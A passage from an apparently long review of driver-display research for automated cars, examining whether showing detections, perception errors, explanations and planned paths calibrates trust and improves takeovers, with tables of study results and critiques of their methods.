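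The researchers followed 74 people in the United States over three days. Some saw no display. The rest finished the first day with a display designed by experts, by themselves or by the algorithm, and the researchers randomly split these people into two groups. The algorithm adjusted one group's designs once on each of the next two days, while the other group kept its first-day designs. Everyone rated a three-minute ride each day.

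The group with continued adjustment gave better ratings on all seven main measures. Its average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.5 to 4.7 on a five-point scale, and its workload fell from 7.3 to 4.9 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale. Over the three days, usefulness averaged 6.29 out of 7 in this group and 4.93 in the group with fixed designs. The fixed group's ratings of usefulness and appearance fell even though the design stayed the same.

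A preferred design lost its appeal within three days, but it is less clear that people's preferences changed. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have rated a display higher because they knew it was responding to them. A third group whose settings changed at random would have helped separate these explanations.

The two groups had the same treatment on day one, so a benefit of continued adjustment should appear as a growing gap between them. The gap grew significantly for workload, perceived safety, appearance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for trust or predictability. Part of the overall difference in trust may therefore have existed before the treatments differed, which weakens the evidence that continued adjustment increased trust.

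The settings changed more from day to day in the group with continued adjustment. Colley and colleagues call that analysis preliminary because some of the logs are incomplete. Even complete logs would be hard to interpret, since an algorithm that proposes new settings will cause some change even if the person's taste stays the same. The final designs differed considerably between people, which is evidence against a single best display for everyone.

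For a supervising driver, the choice of goals is the bigger problem. The algorithm optimizes for trust and perceived safety, and it receives no information about how well the car detects things. If a driver feels calmer with the detections hidden, the algorithm will learn to hide them. A carmaker that used this method under partial automation could remove the signs of poor detection that a driver most needs to see. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure safety, situation awareness or takeovers, and that the optimized designs could affect how people monitor the car.

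### Why more trust is not better calibration

The experiments use different trust scales, but dividing each change in trust by the standard deviation of the ratings makes the results roughly comparable. The table uses the published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Displayed detections | Change in trust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2020: fuller windshield circles | All nearby pedestrians detected | +0.93 |
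| Colley and colleagues, 2021: simulated drive, windshield coloring with signs | Correct | +0.65 |
| Colley and colleagues, 2021: real footage, same type of coloring | Errors and flicker | +0.01 |
| Brandt and colleagues, coloring | Correct | −0.07 |
| Brandt and colleagues, boxes | Correct | −0.20 |

The two large gains come from simulations in which the display showed correct detections. They are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best result among four displays. The gain disappeared when the Ulm researchers used a real detector, which fits the idea that visible errors reduce trust. But the real footage was also shown to different people and had a more complex scene. The DLR study found no gain even with correct detections, perhaps because its participants were judging a car that had just stopped driving itself.

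A rise in trust improves calibration only if it brings people's beliefs closer to the car's actual reliability. Suppose people believe a car will yield to 80% of pedestrians who step into its path, and a display raises that estimate to 90%. If the car actually yields to 99%, their error shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9, but if it yields to only 70%, their error doubles from 10 points to 20. A trust questionnaire would show the same increase in trust in both cases.

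A fall in trust is just as ambiguous. To test calibration, researchers would have to show the same kind of display with a reliable and an unreliable car, and check whether people trust the reliable one more than they would without the display. They could also compare difficult and easy moments within a single drive. None of these experiments did either, and ratings of statements such as "I can rely on the system" can't be converted into a probability that could be checked.

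The questions about detection distance came closest to testing whether people can recognize the particular pedestrian that the car is about to miss, though even a perfect answer would be little evidence that they can. In 2020, a display made people's estimates more accurate. In the 2021 simulation, the displays made no significant difference. People estimated about 30 meters for road users and 35 for signs, when the correct answer was 35 for both.

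The participants also had little reason to look for one. Most imagined being passengers in a highly automated car, and none could brake or be in a crash. They watched the road attentively for a few minutes because the researchers had asked them to.

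## Experiments that show the car's perception errors

Some experiments deliberately let people see or hear a perception system's errors. If these errors teach people the system's limits, trust should fall only in situations where the system is weak.

### What calibration would look like

Suppose a car detects pedestrians reliably in uniform daylight but often misses them when the sun is low behind them. Researchers test drivers in both conditions, with a display that either shows or hides the car's detection errors. They count how often drivers don't press the brake when a pedestrian stands at the curb. The numbers below are invented.

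| | Even daylight | Low sun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors hidden | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors shown, and drivers learn the limit | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Errors shown, and drivers trust the car less everywhere | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Average reliance falls by 20 points whether drivers learn the limit or simply lose trust. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would compare how much more drivers rely on the car in daylight than in low sun:

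calibration effect = (daylight − low sun, errors shown) − (daylight − low sun, errors hidden)

The effect is 40 points if drivers learn that the car is weaker in low sun, and zero if they trust it less everywhere. Subtracting the difference measured with errors hidden matters because low sun makes many drivers warier whatever the screen shows. A general loss of trust does harm in both conditions because drivers brake needlessly in daylight and, in low sun, still rely on the car more often than drivers who have learned its weakness.

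*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that a test of calibration has to measure the automation's capability and compare different levels of it. Most of the experiments below instead vary the errors people notice but keep the quality of the driving the same.

### The Transparency Paradox study

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested whether passengers are better off not knowing about harmless mistakes, such as software mistaking a van for a bus. In the study, 39 adults wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in a simulated highly automated car. Only two had ever ridden in an automated car. Participants heard about the errors in spoken explanations, so the results apply only indirectly to screens.

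Each person took three city drives lasting between four and five and a half minutes.

- On the vague drive, the voice used "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car, "road user" for a pedestrian and "traffic sign" for a traffic light. This wording hid any mistake about an object's type or a light's color.
- On the detailed drive with one error, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong. The voice called a car a van.
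- On the detailed drive with twelve errors, half of the 24 explanations were wrong. The voice called a pedestrian a cyclist, for example, and described a green light as switched off.

In all of these errors, the software misidentified an object's type or state. It didn't miss any road users or detect any that weren't there, and the car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every drive. Passengers could not take over, but they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

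| Average | Vague | Detailed, one error | Detailed, twelve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per drive | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the drive with twelve errors than on either of the other two drives, and felt less safe than on the drive with one error. The paper's abstract also states that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the results don't support this, because perceived safety was almost the same on the vague drive as on the detailed drive with one error.

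The vague drive would have sounded the same no matter how many objects the software misidentified, so comparing it with the twelve-error drive shows roughly how much comfort passengers gain when designers hide frequent errors. Anxiety was more than a point lower on the vague drive. Perceived safety was about a point higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence about passengers wanting to take over is weaker. Omeiza and colleagues report a significant difference between the vague drive and the twelve-error drive, with a corrected p-value of 0.017. However, recalculating from the published average ranks gives 0.017 before correcting for three comparisons and about 0.05 after, so the result is borderline. The two detailed drives did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that hearing more errors made passengers want to take over more.

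The earlier *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) compared only two drives, one with vague explanations and one with detailed explanations and a single error. It found no significant difference in perceived safety or anxiety, but passengers wanted more strongly to take over after detailed explanations (p = 0.037). The researchers suggested that detail helps passengers judge the car's reasoning and notice where they would have driven differently.

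The earlier paper and the 2024 paper almost certainly describe the same 39 people, so the earlier one isn't independent evidence. Its averages are identical to those in the 2024 paper, and several of its average ranks are above 2, which is impossible when people rank only two drives.

Passengers noticed the errors. After the drive with twelve errors, 25 of the 39 commented that the explanations were implausible, compared with 3 after the drive with one error. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking that the car was making the right decisions, which would be an improvement in a driver who has to supervise the car.

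Another passenger wanted more control, particularly at traffic lights, because they thought a human could better tell whether a light was working. This comment is the study's clearest sign that trust fell where the software was weak, but it came from only one person, and the mistakes about lights never affected the driving.

Pressing a button is closer to taking action than giving a rating is. Passengers pressed the button about 3.3 more times in the drive with twelve errors than in the other detailed drive, which had one. If errors prompted all the extra presses, passengers reacted to roughly three in ten of the eleven extra errors. They may have judged the rest harmless or failed to notice them.

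Omeiza and colleagues also compared passengers' gaze with that of a researcher who kept watching the lane ahead and the road users mentioned. Passengers' gaze was on average closest to the researcher's on the twelve-error drive, which could mean that the errors made passengers more watchful. But the paper's discussion contradicts its table by stating that gaze diverged most on that drive, and one researcher's gaze is a weak standard.

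### Wrong explanations for correct driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested a larger group and kept the driving the same. The 232 participants came from across the United States and were 24 years old on average. They watched 10- to 30-second simulated videos online of a car handling situations such as a pedestrian crossing in fog or another driver cutting in.

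Each person saw nine scenes three times, each time with a different explanation shown on the car's dashboard and spoken aloud. One version correctly described what the car was doing and why. Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, and the third got both wrong. The driving was always correct, because the researchers excluded three scenes in which the car sped, crossed the center line or yielded improperly.

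Kaufman gives these averages in a later account of the experiment:

| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Preference for relying on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |

Kaufman converted viewers' yes-or-no preference for relying on the car to a scale from 1 to 10. If 1 means nobody and 10 means everybody, viewers preferred to rely on the car in about 29% of cases when the explanation was correct, 16% when the reason was wrong, and 7% when both parts were wrong. These were stated preferences, since viewers could not take control.

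Participants also rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanation was wrong, although the maneuver was identical. The lower rating was mistaken as a judgment of the driving they had just watched, but it could be sensible as a prediction, since a car that brakes for the wrong reason may have braked correctly by chance and may not brake next time. Whether the prediction is right depends on whether the explanation comes from the software that drives the car or from a separate program, as it may with an end-to-end network.

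Kaufman and colleagues found that people reacted worse to errors when the errors were more severe and when the scene seemed more dangerous. This isn't evidence that their reactions were calibrated to how well the car drove, because it handled the dangerous scenes as well as the easy ones. People also saw the same scene three times, which made the differences between explanations obvious and probably enlarged the effects.

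Errors can lower trust only if people notice them. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong AI explanations and believe the system anyway. Passengers can check a car's explanation by looking through the windshield, but a driver who has stopped looking at the road doesn't make that check.

### Detection errors in people's own videos

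Jansen and colleagues showed people real perception errors, both objects that the software missed and objects it detected that weren't there. They asked 22 people, mostly students in Ulm, Germany, to film a scene they thought would be difficult for an automated car. Software then colored the road users and signs it detected and put circles above pedestrians to show whether it predicted they would cross. Each participant watched and rated their own video with and without these graphics.

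The researchers did not count the errors, but participants described many in their comments. The software missed cars directly ahead, large trucks and trailers. It marked roadside posts and pictures of people on a bus as pedestrians, and trash containers as cars. It predicted that people walking along the sidewalk would cross. No automated system drove in these videos, which participants filmed while someone else drove or while standing on the street.

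| Average rating | Without graphics | With graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.09 |
| Recognizes all signs (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 3.68 |
| Recognizes all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| Predicts all pedestrians' intentions (1 to 7) | 4.77 | 3.86 |
| Steers well (1 to 7) | 5.23 | 5.73 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 16.4 | 20.3 |

Trust barely changed, but people rated particular abilities lower. The rating for signs fell significantly, which fits the comments about signs the software had missed. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn a specific limit of the software from seeing its errors. The rating for pedestrian intentions also fell, but the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

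The unchanged pedestrian rating also makes sense, because the question was whether the car recognizes all pedestrians, and a car that marks a post as a pedestrian can still recognize every real one. But the rating for steering rose significantly, although the graphics did not show a planned path and some videos were filmed on foot. Participants may therefore have learned something true about how the car recognizes signs but drawn an unfounded conclusion about its steering. With 22 people and about 20 measures, some of these changes may also be due to chance.

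In a separate experiment, 76 people in the United States watched the city drive from the 2022 Ulm study, once without graphics and once with detections, predictions and the planned path. With the graphics, mental workload rose from 9.5 to 12.0 on a 20-point scale. Trust rose from 3.07 to 3.22 and the rating for recognizing pedestrians fell from 5.01 to 4.83, but neither change was significant. In the 2022 study, showing predictions had lowered the pedestrian rating by more than a point, so the effect may depend on the audience or on how researchers compare the displays.

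### Predictions drawn with their uncertainty

A display can also show that a prediction might be wrong before anyone sees it fail. In a 2023 study, Colley and colleagues tried this by drawing other vehicles' predicted paths and the car's own planned path on a simulated windshield.

To choose a design for the paths, the researchers first ran an online experiment in which 280 people in the United States each watched a two-minute simulated ride with error-free predictions. Twelve groups saw paths with different combinations of shape, color and transparency, and one group saw no paths. No design significantly changed trust, perceived safety or workload compared with showing no paths. Paths that faded with distance were harder to understand, so the researchers chose a solid line that ran from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

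In the main experiment, 238 other people in the United States watched a video of a real drive of nearly seven minutes through a calm town. A neural network predicted six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds, but the researchers drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. The network had a miss rate of 63% on a benchmark of recorded traffic. The researchers don't give an error rate for the video, and they treated any inaccuracies as part of the uncertainty that the colors conveyed.

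A person drove during the recording, and viewers could only give ratings. Showing the predicted paths made no significant difference to how well people thought the car recognized other vehicles or predicted their movements. But steering ratings averaged 5.14 out of 7 without any lines and 6.03 with only the predicted paths. Showing the car's own path raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. According to the paper's abstract, the predictions also made people feel safer, but the results show no significant difference in perceived safety.

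Wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of identical driving in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, and colored lines raised it in this one. People evidently judge a car's driving partly by how well the car communicates, so a carmaker could improve owners' opinion of the driving by improving only the display.

The colors worried one viewer, who doubted whether the car could handle the drive. Colley and colleagues argue that such nervousness can be desirable, depending on what the person believed beforehand, and acknowledge that nobody knows how to determine the right level of trust.

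### Missing and misplaced highlights

Highlighting a hazard helps people find it, but may make them overlook another that the software has left unmarked. In *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*, Wolfe and colleagues tested visual cues that appeared on real road videos at the moment a hazard began. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) summarizes the main results. A cue at the hazard's location helped people find it faster, even when only half of the cues were in the right place. When a cue was in the wrong place, people located the hazard correctly far less often.

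When a cue was in the wrong place, the real hazard was visible but unmarked, while a highlight drew attention elsewhere. This is good evidence, based on performance rather than ratings, that people can overlook an unmarked hazard. The effect may be smaller on the road, because half of the cues were wrong, far more than a usable warning system could allow, and the marks were on the video itself, whereas most production displays put them on a separate screen.

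A missing warning seems to do less harm when nothing else misdirects attention. In an experiment by Song and Wolfe, 46 drivers aged 18 to 25 watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds and pressed a key to show whether the hazard was on the left or right. In one part, beeps sounded at some point between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after, except in one clip in five, which had no beeps. In another part, no clips had beeps.

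Beeps made drivers respond faster at every time tested. Drivers responded on average 77 milliseconds after the hazard began when the beeps came half a second early, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps came with the hazard. When expected beeps didn't come, drivers were no slower than in the part without beeps, so they evidently hadn't started waiting for the sound, unlike the drivers in Petersen's simulator who waited for an instruction.

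But every clip contained a hazard, and the task was to find it, so these drivers had a strong reason to keep looking. A commuter whose car has gone months without a serious error has much less reason. The experiment also can't show what happens when a display highlights nine pedestrians and omits the tenth, because the beeps did not mark locations.

To test whether highlighting some road users makes drivers less likely to notice an unmarked pedestrian, researchers would need to measure awareness of each road user separately. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) describes a simulator study in which drivers answered questions about individual road users, both with and without augmented-reality highlights. Researchers could ask the same questions after leaving one pedestrian unmarked and highlighting the other road users.

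### Do visible errors teach or alarm?

There is fairly strong evidence, at least from ratings, that seeing a car's perception errors alarms people. Passengers in the Transparency Paradox study became anxious about errors that never affected the driving, and viewers in Kaufman and colleagues' study lost confidence in a car that drove correctly. But a single wrong explanation in 22 caused no measurable rise in anxiety. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that anxiety may rise sharply beyond some error rate, but an experiment with only two rates can't locate such a threshold.

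The errors were also harmless only because the researchers designed them that way. On a real road, mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian could make the software predict the cyclist's speed incorrectly. Omeiza and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes could lead to worse driving decisions in complicated traffic. A passenger who hears a wrong label usually can't tell whether it matters, so some anxiety is reasonable.

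Flicker can also distract viewers. None of these experiments compares a flickering display with a smoothed display of the same detections, so the closest evidence is the comments that Jansen and colleagues collected. Their software processed each frame separately, and they kept the resulting flicker to convey uncertainty. One viewer wrote that the flicker made it "tough to understand what is what." Another said the flashing was distracting and delayed their noticing some cars and pedestrians. If this is common, flicker that reveals the detector's weaknesses can also make people slower to notice hazards.

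A different participant noticed from the graphics that the software was slow to mark a car coming from the right, and concluded that there might have been a crash if the other car hadn't stopped. Advocates of transparency hope drivers will use the graphics this way. There was no smoothed version for comparison, so it is unclear which reaction is more typical, or whether the late detection would have been just as noticeable without the flicker.

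These experiments were also too short to show whether people learn to ignore glitches. The longest drives lasted about seven minutes, while Tesla owners watched the cars on their displays tremble for years. Song and Wolfe note that false alarms often make people respond less to warnings, but that in some simulator studies, drivers braked faster with warnings than without them even when more than 20% were false alarms. Drivers may learn to ignore a flickering figure sooner than an alarm, since the figure doesn't call for a response.

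The best evidence that people can use information about a system's weakness comes from experiments in which they could act on it. Colley and colleagues summarize two of them. Beller and colleagues (2013) displayed a simple face-like symbol when the automation reached its limits, and drivers who saw it took over with more time left before a collision. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used bars to show how certain the automation was, and drivers who saw them took over faster. Drivers' trust in the automation rose in Beller's experiment but fell in Helldin's.

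Both displays improved takeovers, so a rise or fall in average trust is a poor guide to whether drivers have learned when to step in. The displays also indicated directly that the automation was having difficulty, so drivers did not have to infer this from mistakes in a picture of what the car perceived. Like any warning, they can't help when the automation fails without detecting the failure.

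## Experiments with planned-path and maneuver previews

The software can warn the driver only about problems it detects, but it displays its planned path even when the plan is flawed. A driver may therefore see the path run through a pedestrian the car has failed to detect. Several experiments have tested whether people notice such conflicts and take over in time.

### What a line, an arrow and a message reveal

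*Can Automated Vehicles be safer by sharing the Vehicle's Intended Pathway*, a project page from Queensland University of Technology, gives two examples of what a driver might want to know in advance: whether the car has seen a bend beside a cliff edge, and whether it will give way at a stop sign. A line that curves with the road shows that the car has seen the bend, but a line that continues past the stop sign doesn't show whether the car will stop first. Designers have to end the line at the sign or mark the braking with color.

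A path line usually shows only the next few seconds of travel. An arrow can appear much earlier if the navigation route already fixes the turn, as with Reality View's arrows over side streets, but it shows only the direction and perhaps the place. A text message or icon names the maneuver and can add a reason ("Changing lanes to pass a truck"), but the driver has to read it, and it rarely shows the exact course. None of these previews covers everything the car might do. For example, an arrow for a left turn doesn't show whether the car will wait for an oncoming bus.

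### How much time a path gives the driver

At 15 m/s (about 34 mph), a 60-meter path reaches four seconds ahead. Suppose the far end of the line has just touched a stopped car that the software has missed. The driver can't use all four seconds to respond, because the car also needs room to stop. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 16 meters from that speed, so the driver has to brake within the first 44 meters, or 2.9 seconds. The general rule for a stationary obstacle is:

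time to respond = path length in seconds − speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

*Improvement of driver active interventions during automated driving by displaying trajectory pointers* (Ono, Sasaki and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which drivers took 2.96 ± 1.96 seconds to respond to a takeover request. A driver with the average response time would narrowly fail to stop before hitting the stopped car, and one who took 1.96 seconds longer would hit it before braking.

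Those drivers were responding to a request, but a displayed path makes no sound to alert the driver. If a driver needs one second to look at the line and compare it with the road, and another to decide that something is wrong, only 0.9 seconds remain to move a foot to the brake. If the line is on a center screen that the driver checks every four seconds, the driver will see the conflict two seconds late on average, and even a quick decision will then leave almost no time to act.

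The table gives the time to respond at other speeds, with the same hard braking.

| Speed | 60-meter path | Four-second path |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 2.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 1.6 s | 2.6 s |
| 31 m/s (70 mph) | None | 1.8 s |

A path of fixed length doesn't help a driver stop at highway speed, and even a path that always covers four seconds leaves less time to start braking as the car goes faster. Drivers can sometimes still steer around an obstacle when it is too late to brake for it, but they don't regain full control immediately. iMOVE Australia's *CHAD WP1 Factsheet* (2023) reports that driving was less stable in the first five seconds after a takeover in a trial where members of the public sat behind the wheel of a highly automated vehicle.

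### The photo experiment on shared intended pathways

In 2023, researchers on the QUT project tested whether people could read a path, which they called a shared intended pathway, that shows a coming failure. The online experiment had 394 licensed drivers, mostly in Queensland, with an average age of 28. The researchers described the car as conditionally automated but told participants that a person had to supervise it, so the task was closer to partial automation.

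Each participant saw six photos of traffic, in random order, with a colored path drawn on the road. Green meant that the car would speed up or hold its speed, yellow that it would neither accelerate nor brake, and red that it would brake. Green and yellow overlap, since a car that holds its speed neither accelerates nor brakes. Every scene had a safe and an unsafe version that differed only in the path, and the unsafe path led to an imminent crash. Two of the four versions of each scene also had blue boxes around the road users, signs and lights that the car had recognized.

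Participants had to decide whether a human needed to intervene, then rated their trust and how useful and easy to understand the display was.

| | Safe path | Unsafe path |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 2.24 |
| Time to answer | 6.0 s | 4.8 s |

Participants answered correctly 87% of the time. The researchers didn't publish separate rates for hits and false alarms, but they reported more wrong answers on unsafe photos. Participants therefore caught fewer than 87% of the failures, and they were more likely to overlook a failure than to intervene needlessly.

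The 87% may also include the practice trials. Six photos from each of 394 people would give 2,364 answers, but the analysis has 3,151, which is almost exactly eight per person. Each participant did two practice trials and had to choose the correct answer in each before going on. If those trials are in the total and all count as correct, accuracy on the test photos was about 83%.

Either figure is well above the 50% expected from guessing. But every participant saw a path, so the experiment can't show how many of the failures they would have caught without one. The instructions also told participants to answer "yes" whenever the path forecast an unsafe maneuver. The experiment shows that most people can read a path once someone has explained it and asked them to judge it, which is necessary for the display to work on the road.

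The trust ratings follow the danger closely, falling by more than three points when the car is about to crash. This is much closer to calibration than the average rise or fall in trust that most display experiments report. However, the result partly reflects the wording of the questions, since one item asked whether people trusted the vehicle to avoid an unsafe maneuver ahead, just after they had seen it planning one.

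The boxes had no significant effect on accuracy, speed, trust or usefulness. Trust averaged 3.87 with boxes and 3.84 without. But the boxes were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of a scene, so they could not help anyone tell the two apart. If a car draws a box around a pedestrian but still plans to drive through her, the error is in its planning, which the boxes don't show. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice a missing box, which the researchers proposed as a follow-up.

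Still photos also remove most of what makes supervision difficult. Participants knew they would have to make a judgment, and the scene didn't change while they decided. They took 4.8 seconds on unsafe photos, including the time to move the cursor and click. A car at 15 m/s would travel 71 meters in that time, which is farther than the full 60-meter path. Nobody had asked participants to respond as quickly as they would in traffic, so the figure doesn't measure takeover time, but it does suggest that people don't read a path instantly.

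*Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024) describes a companion experiment with six videos of 10 to 15 seconds and a condition with no display. Showing the path reduced stress, and both the path and the boxes raised perceived usefulness and people's intention to use automated cars. The summary of results mentions no gain in trust or situation awareness, although the researchers measured both. Lower stress is good if the car is driving well, but it could make a supervising driver less alert. Both reports give the same number of participants and the same average age to two decimal places, so the two experiments almost certainly used the same people, although one report has 64% women and the other 64% men.

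### Which failures a path exposes

A displayed path shows how the car plans to respond to what it has perceived, which object boxes alone don't show. In the classical chain, the planner relies on detected objects, so if the car misses a pedestrian in its way, the path runs through the place where she is standing. The path also reveals some errors that happen after detection, such as when the software correctly detects a cyclist but wrongly expects him to turn off the road. To find either error, the driver needs to check only the strip of road the car is about to use, rather than every road user, as they would with boxes alone.

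Drivers find it hard to recognize when an automation error makes the car drift slowly out of its lane. Spiessl developed a path display for this situation, which lets the driver see the predicted line leave the lane before the car does.

Other failures leave the line looking normal.

- **Late braking along a correct path.** The line follows the lane perfectly, but the car should already be slowing for the queue ahead. Color or a stopping point can reveal this only if the driver knows where braking ought to begin.
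- **A plan that changes after the driver looks.** A line that went around a parked van a moment ago may now go through its open door.
- **A moving road user who isn't in the path yet.** The line crosses empty asphalt, and a pedestrian will reach the same spot two seconds later. The driver has to predict the meeting point without help from the display.
- **An error in carrying out the plan.** The line shows the intended course, and on a slippery bend the car may not follow it.

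A line that shows only steering will also overlap the car ahead in ordinary traffic, even when the software is going to brake. Drivers who see this hundreds of times will learn that the overlap usually means nothing, but it is the sign they would need to recognize in a failure. Ending the line at the planned stopping point avoids this. If an end-to-end network drives the car, the line has to come from the network's actual output. Otherwise, it could show a path around an obstacle that the car is about to hit.

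### Simulator tests with real takeovers

Ono and colleagues compared a continuous path with a preview that appeared only when the plan changed. They used a Toyota simulator with a full car cabin and a small schematic display in the driver's forward view. One group saw three markers for the car's sideways position one, two and three seconds ahead. The other group saw an arrow whenever the car planned to move sideways. Both groups also saw a yellow triangle when the car detected an object in the road.

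The car drove 25 km along an urban expressway in about 20 minutes. It overtook slower vehicles and steered around an object. Near the end, it failed to detect another object, and the display kept showing a car going straight ahead.

| | Continuous markers | Arrow when the plan changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who avoided the object | 19 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Time to collision when drivers gripped the wheel | 4.0 s | 2.2 s |
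| Time to collision when drivers overrode the steering | 3.1 s | 2.0 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. The likely reason is that drivers see no arrow both when the road is clear and when the car has missed an obstacle. The straight markers explicitly showed that the car was going to continue straight, which drivers could compare with the object in front of them.

Drivers with the markers gripped the wheel an average of four seconds before the collision. The farthest marker reached only three seconds ahead, so they were evidently not waiting for a marker to touch the object. A car has to move sideways before it reaches an obstacle to go around it, so markers that stay straight for too long reveal the failure early. A short path is therefore somewhat more useful than the stopping calculation suggests.

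The experiment has weaknesses. All 48 participants came from within the company, and they were told to watch the traffic constantly because the system was limited. The researchers excluded four people because of abnormal data, three of them from the group with markers. If those three had hit the object and the fourth had avoided it, the difference in collisions would no longer be significant. The experiment also had no group without a preview, so it shows that markers worked better than an arrow but not how much either one helps.

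*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) included such a group and also tested the missing boxes that the photo experiment had left out. Its 48 drivers, all familiar with driver-assistance systems, supervised a partially automated car in a motion simulator. A quarter had no display, and the others saw boxes around detected objects, a green path covering the next three to five seconds, or both. Half drove by day and half at night.

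Each driver experienced six silent failures, in which no alarm sounded. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a parked car pulling out. The other three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. When the car failed, the display left out the box around the hazard, showed the path going through the hazard, or did both.

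Showing the path raised trust by about 16 points compared with no display, and showing the path with boxes raised it by about 21. Trust scores averaged 46. Boxes alone raised self-rated situation awareness by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Awareness was significantly lower with the path and boxes together than with boxes alone, and Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to clutter. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, which they did in 85% of the recorded events.

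The trust result is somewhat suspect. Drivers rated their trust after each failure, and the car failed equally often whatever the display showed. Yet drivers who had just seen a planned path lead into a hazard trusted the system more than drivers who had seen nothing. They may have been rating how accurately the display showed the car's plans, in which case their higher trust was reasonable. If they were rating the driving, the path had led them to trust the car too much.

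Wang and colleagues also report an indirect benefit, in which the displays raised situation awareness and drivers with higher awareness took over more often. But drivers filled in the awareness questionnaire after the event, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who had just caught a failure would naturally feel better informed than someone who had just crashed, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. With 12 people per display, the study could also easily have missed a moderate direct effect of the displays. The researchers also write in their discussion that awareness was higher at night, but their results show it was lower.

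A takeover counted as successful if the driver braked or steered before the collision, and the simulator then paused. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before impact. By the stopping rule above, that is barely enough time to stop from 15 m/s even with immediate full braking, so some of the takeovers counted as successful might have ended in a crash.

Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) also studied silent failures under partial automation in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*. According to Wang and colleagues, the projected path improved takeover responses. *Walking the Line*, a presentation from Jung's laboratory at Kennesaw State University, describes the comparison such research needs, in which people supervise the same simulated car with or without the path.

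*GPS Effect on a Take-Over Response from a Level-2 Automated Vehicle*, from the same laboratory, presents the hypothesis that drivers who take over in an emergency at a T-junction will steer in the direction of the displayed route. If so, displaying a faulty planned path could also lead drivers to steer along it. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the hypothesis.

Visual guidance may help drivers choose the right maneuver more than it helps them react faster. In another simulator experiment, the car asked drivers to take over, and some saw a colored carpet on the road or an arrow that recommended a maneuver. These drivers didn't react to the request any sooner than the others, but they more often chose correctly between braking and changing lanes.

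### How much to explain about a lane change

A driver who sees that the car is about to change lanes may want to know why. *Investigating drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles' decisions of lane changing events*, a University of Michigan-Dearborn study by Ayoub and Zhou, varied how much of the reason for a lane change people saw. The researchers trained a model on recorded highway traffic to predict lane changes. They explained its predictions with LIME, which builds a simple approximation of a model around one case to estimate which inputs mattered most there.

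Each of the 250 online participants saw a fixed number of facts, from three to seven, about each lane change, such as the distance to the car ahead or the speed of the car behind in the next lane. The facts appeared in 20 tables and 20 pictures. Ayoub and Zhou removed people who had rushed and analyzed the responses of the remaining 190. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Number of facts | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
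|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, table | 4.03 | 4.06 | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.42 |
| Mental demand, picture | 3.31 | 3.62 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| Trust, table | 4.33 | 4.23 | 4.11 | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Trust, picture | 4.74 | 4.59 | 3.97 | 4.72 | 4.64 |
| Perceived risk, picture | 3.68 | 4.04 | 4.47 | 4.69 | 5.00 |

Pictures took less effort than tables, which supports drawing the gap in the next lane instead of listing its size. Perceived risk rose steadily as the pictures showed more of the surrounding traffic, although the lane changes were the same. A sparse preview can therefore make a maneuver look safer. The study didn't compare people's ratings with the actual danger, so it is unknown whether those with more information judged the risk better.

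Ayoub and Zhou recommend four to six facts in a picture, partly because participants preferred the middle of the range. But in both formats, trust was lowest with five facts. A different group saw each number of facts, so the group that saw five may have been more skeptical. The scenes were also still, and participants could take as long as they liked, but a driver at 70 mph couldn't read six distances and speeds before the car moved over.

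### Asking for approval, and announcing everything

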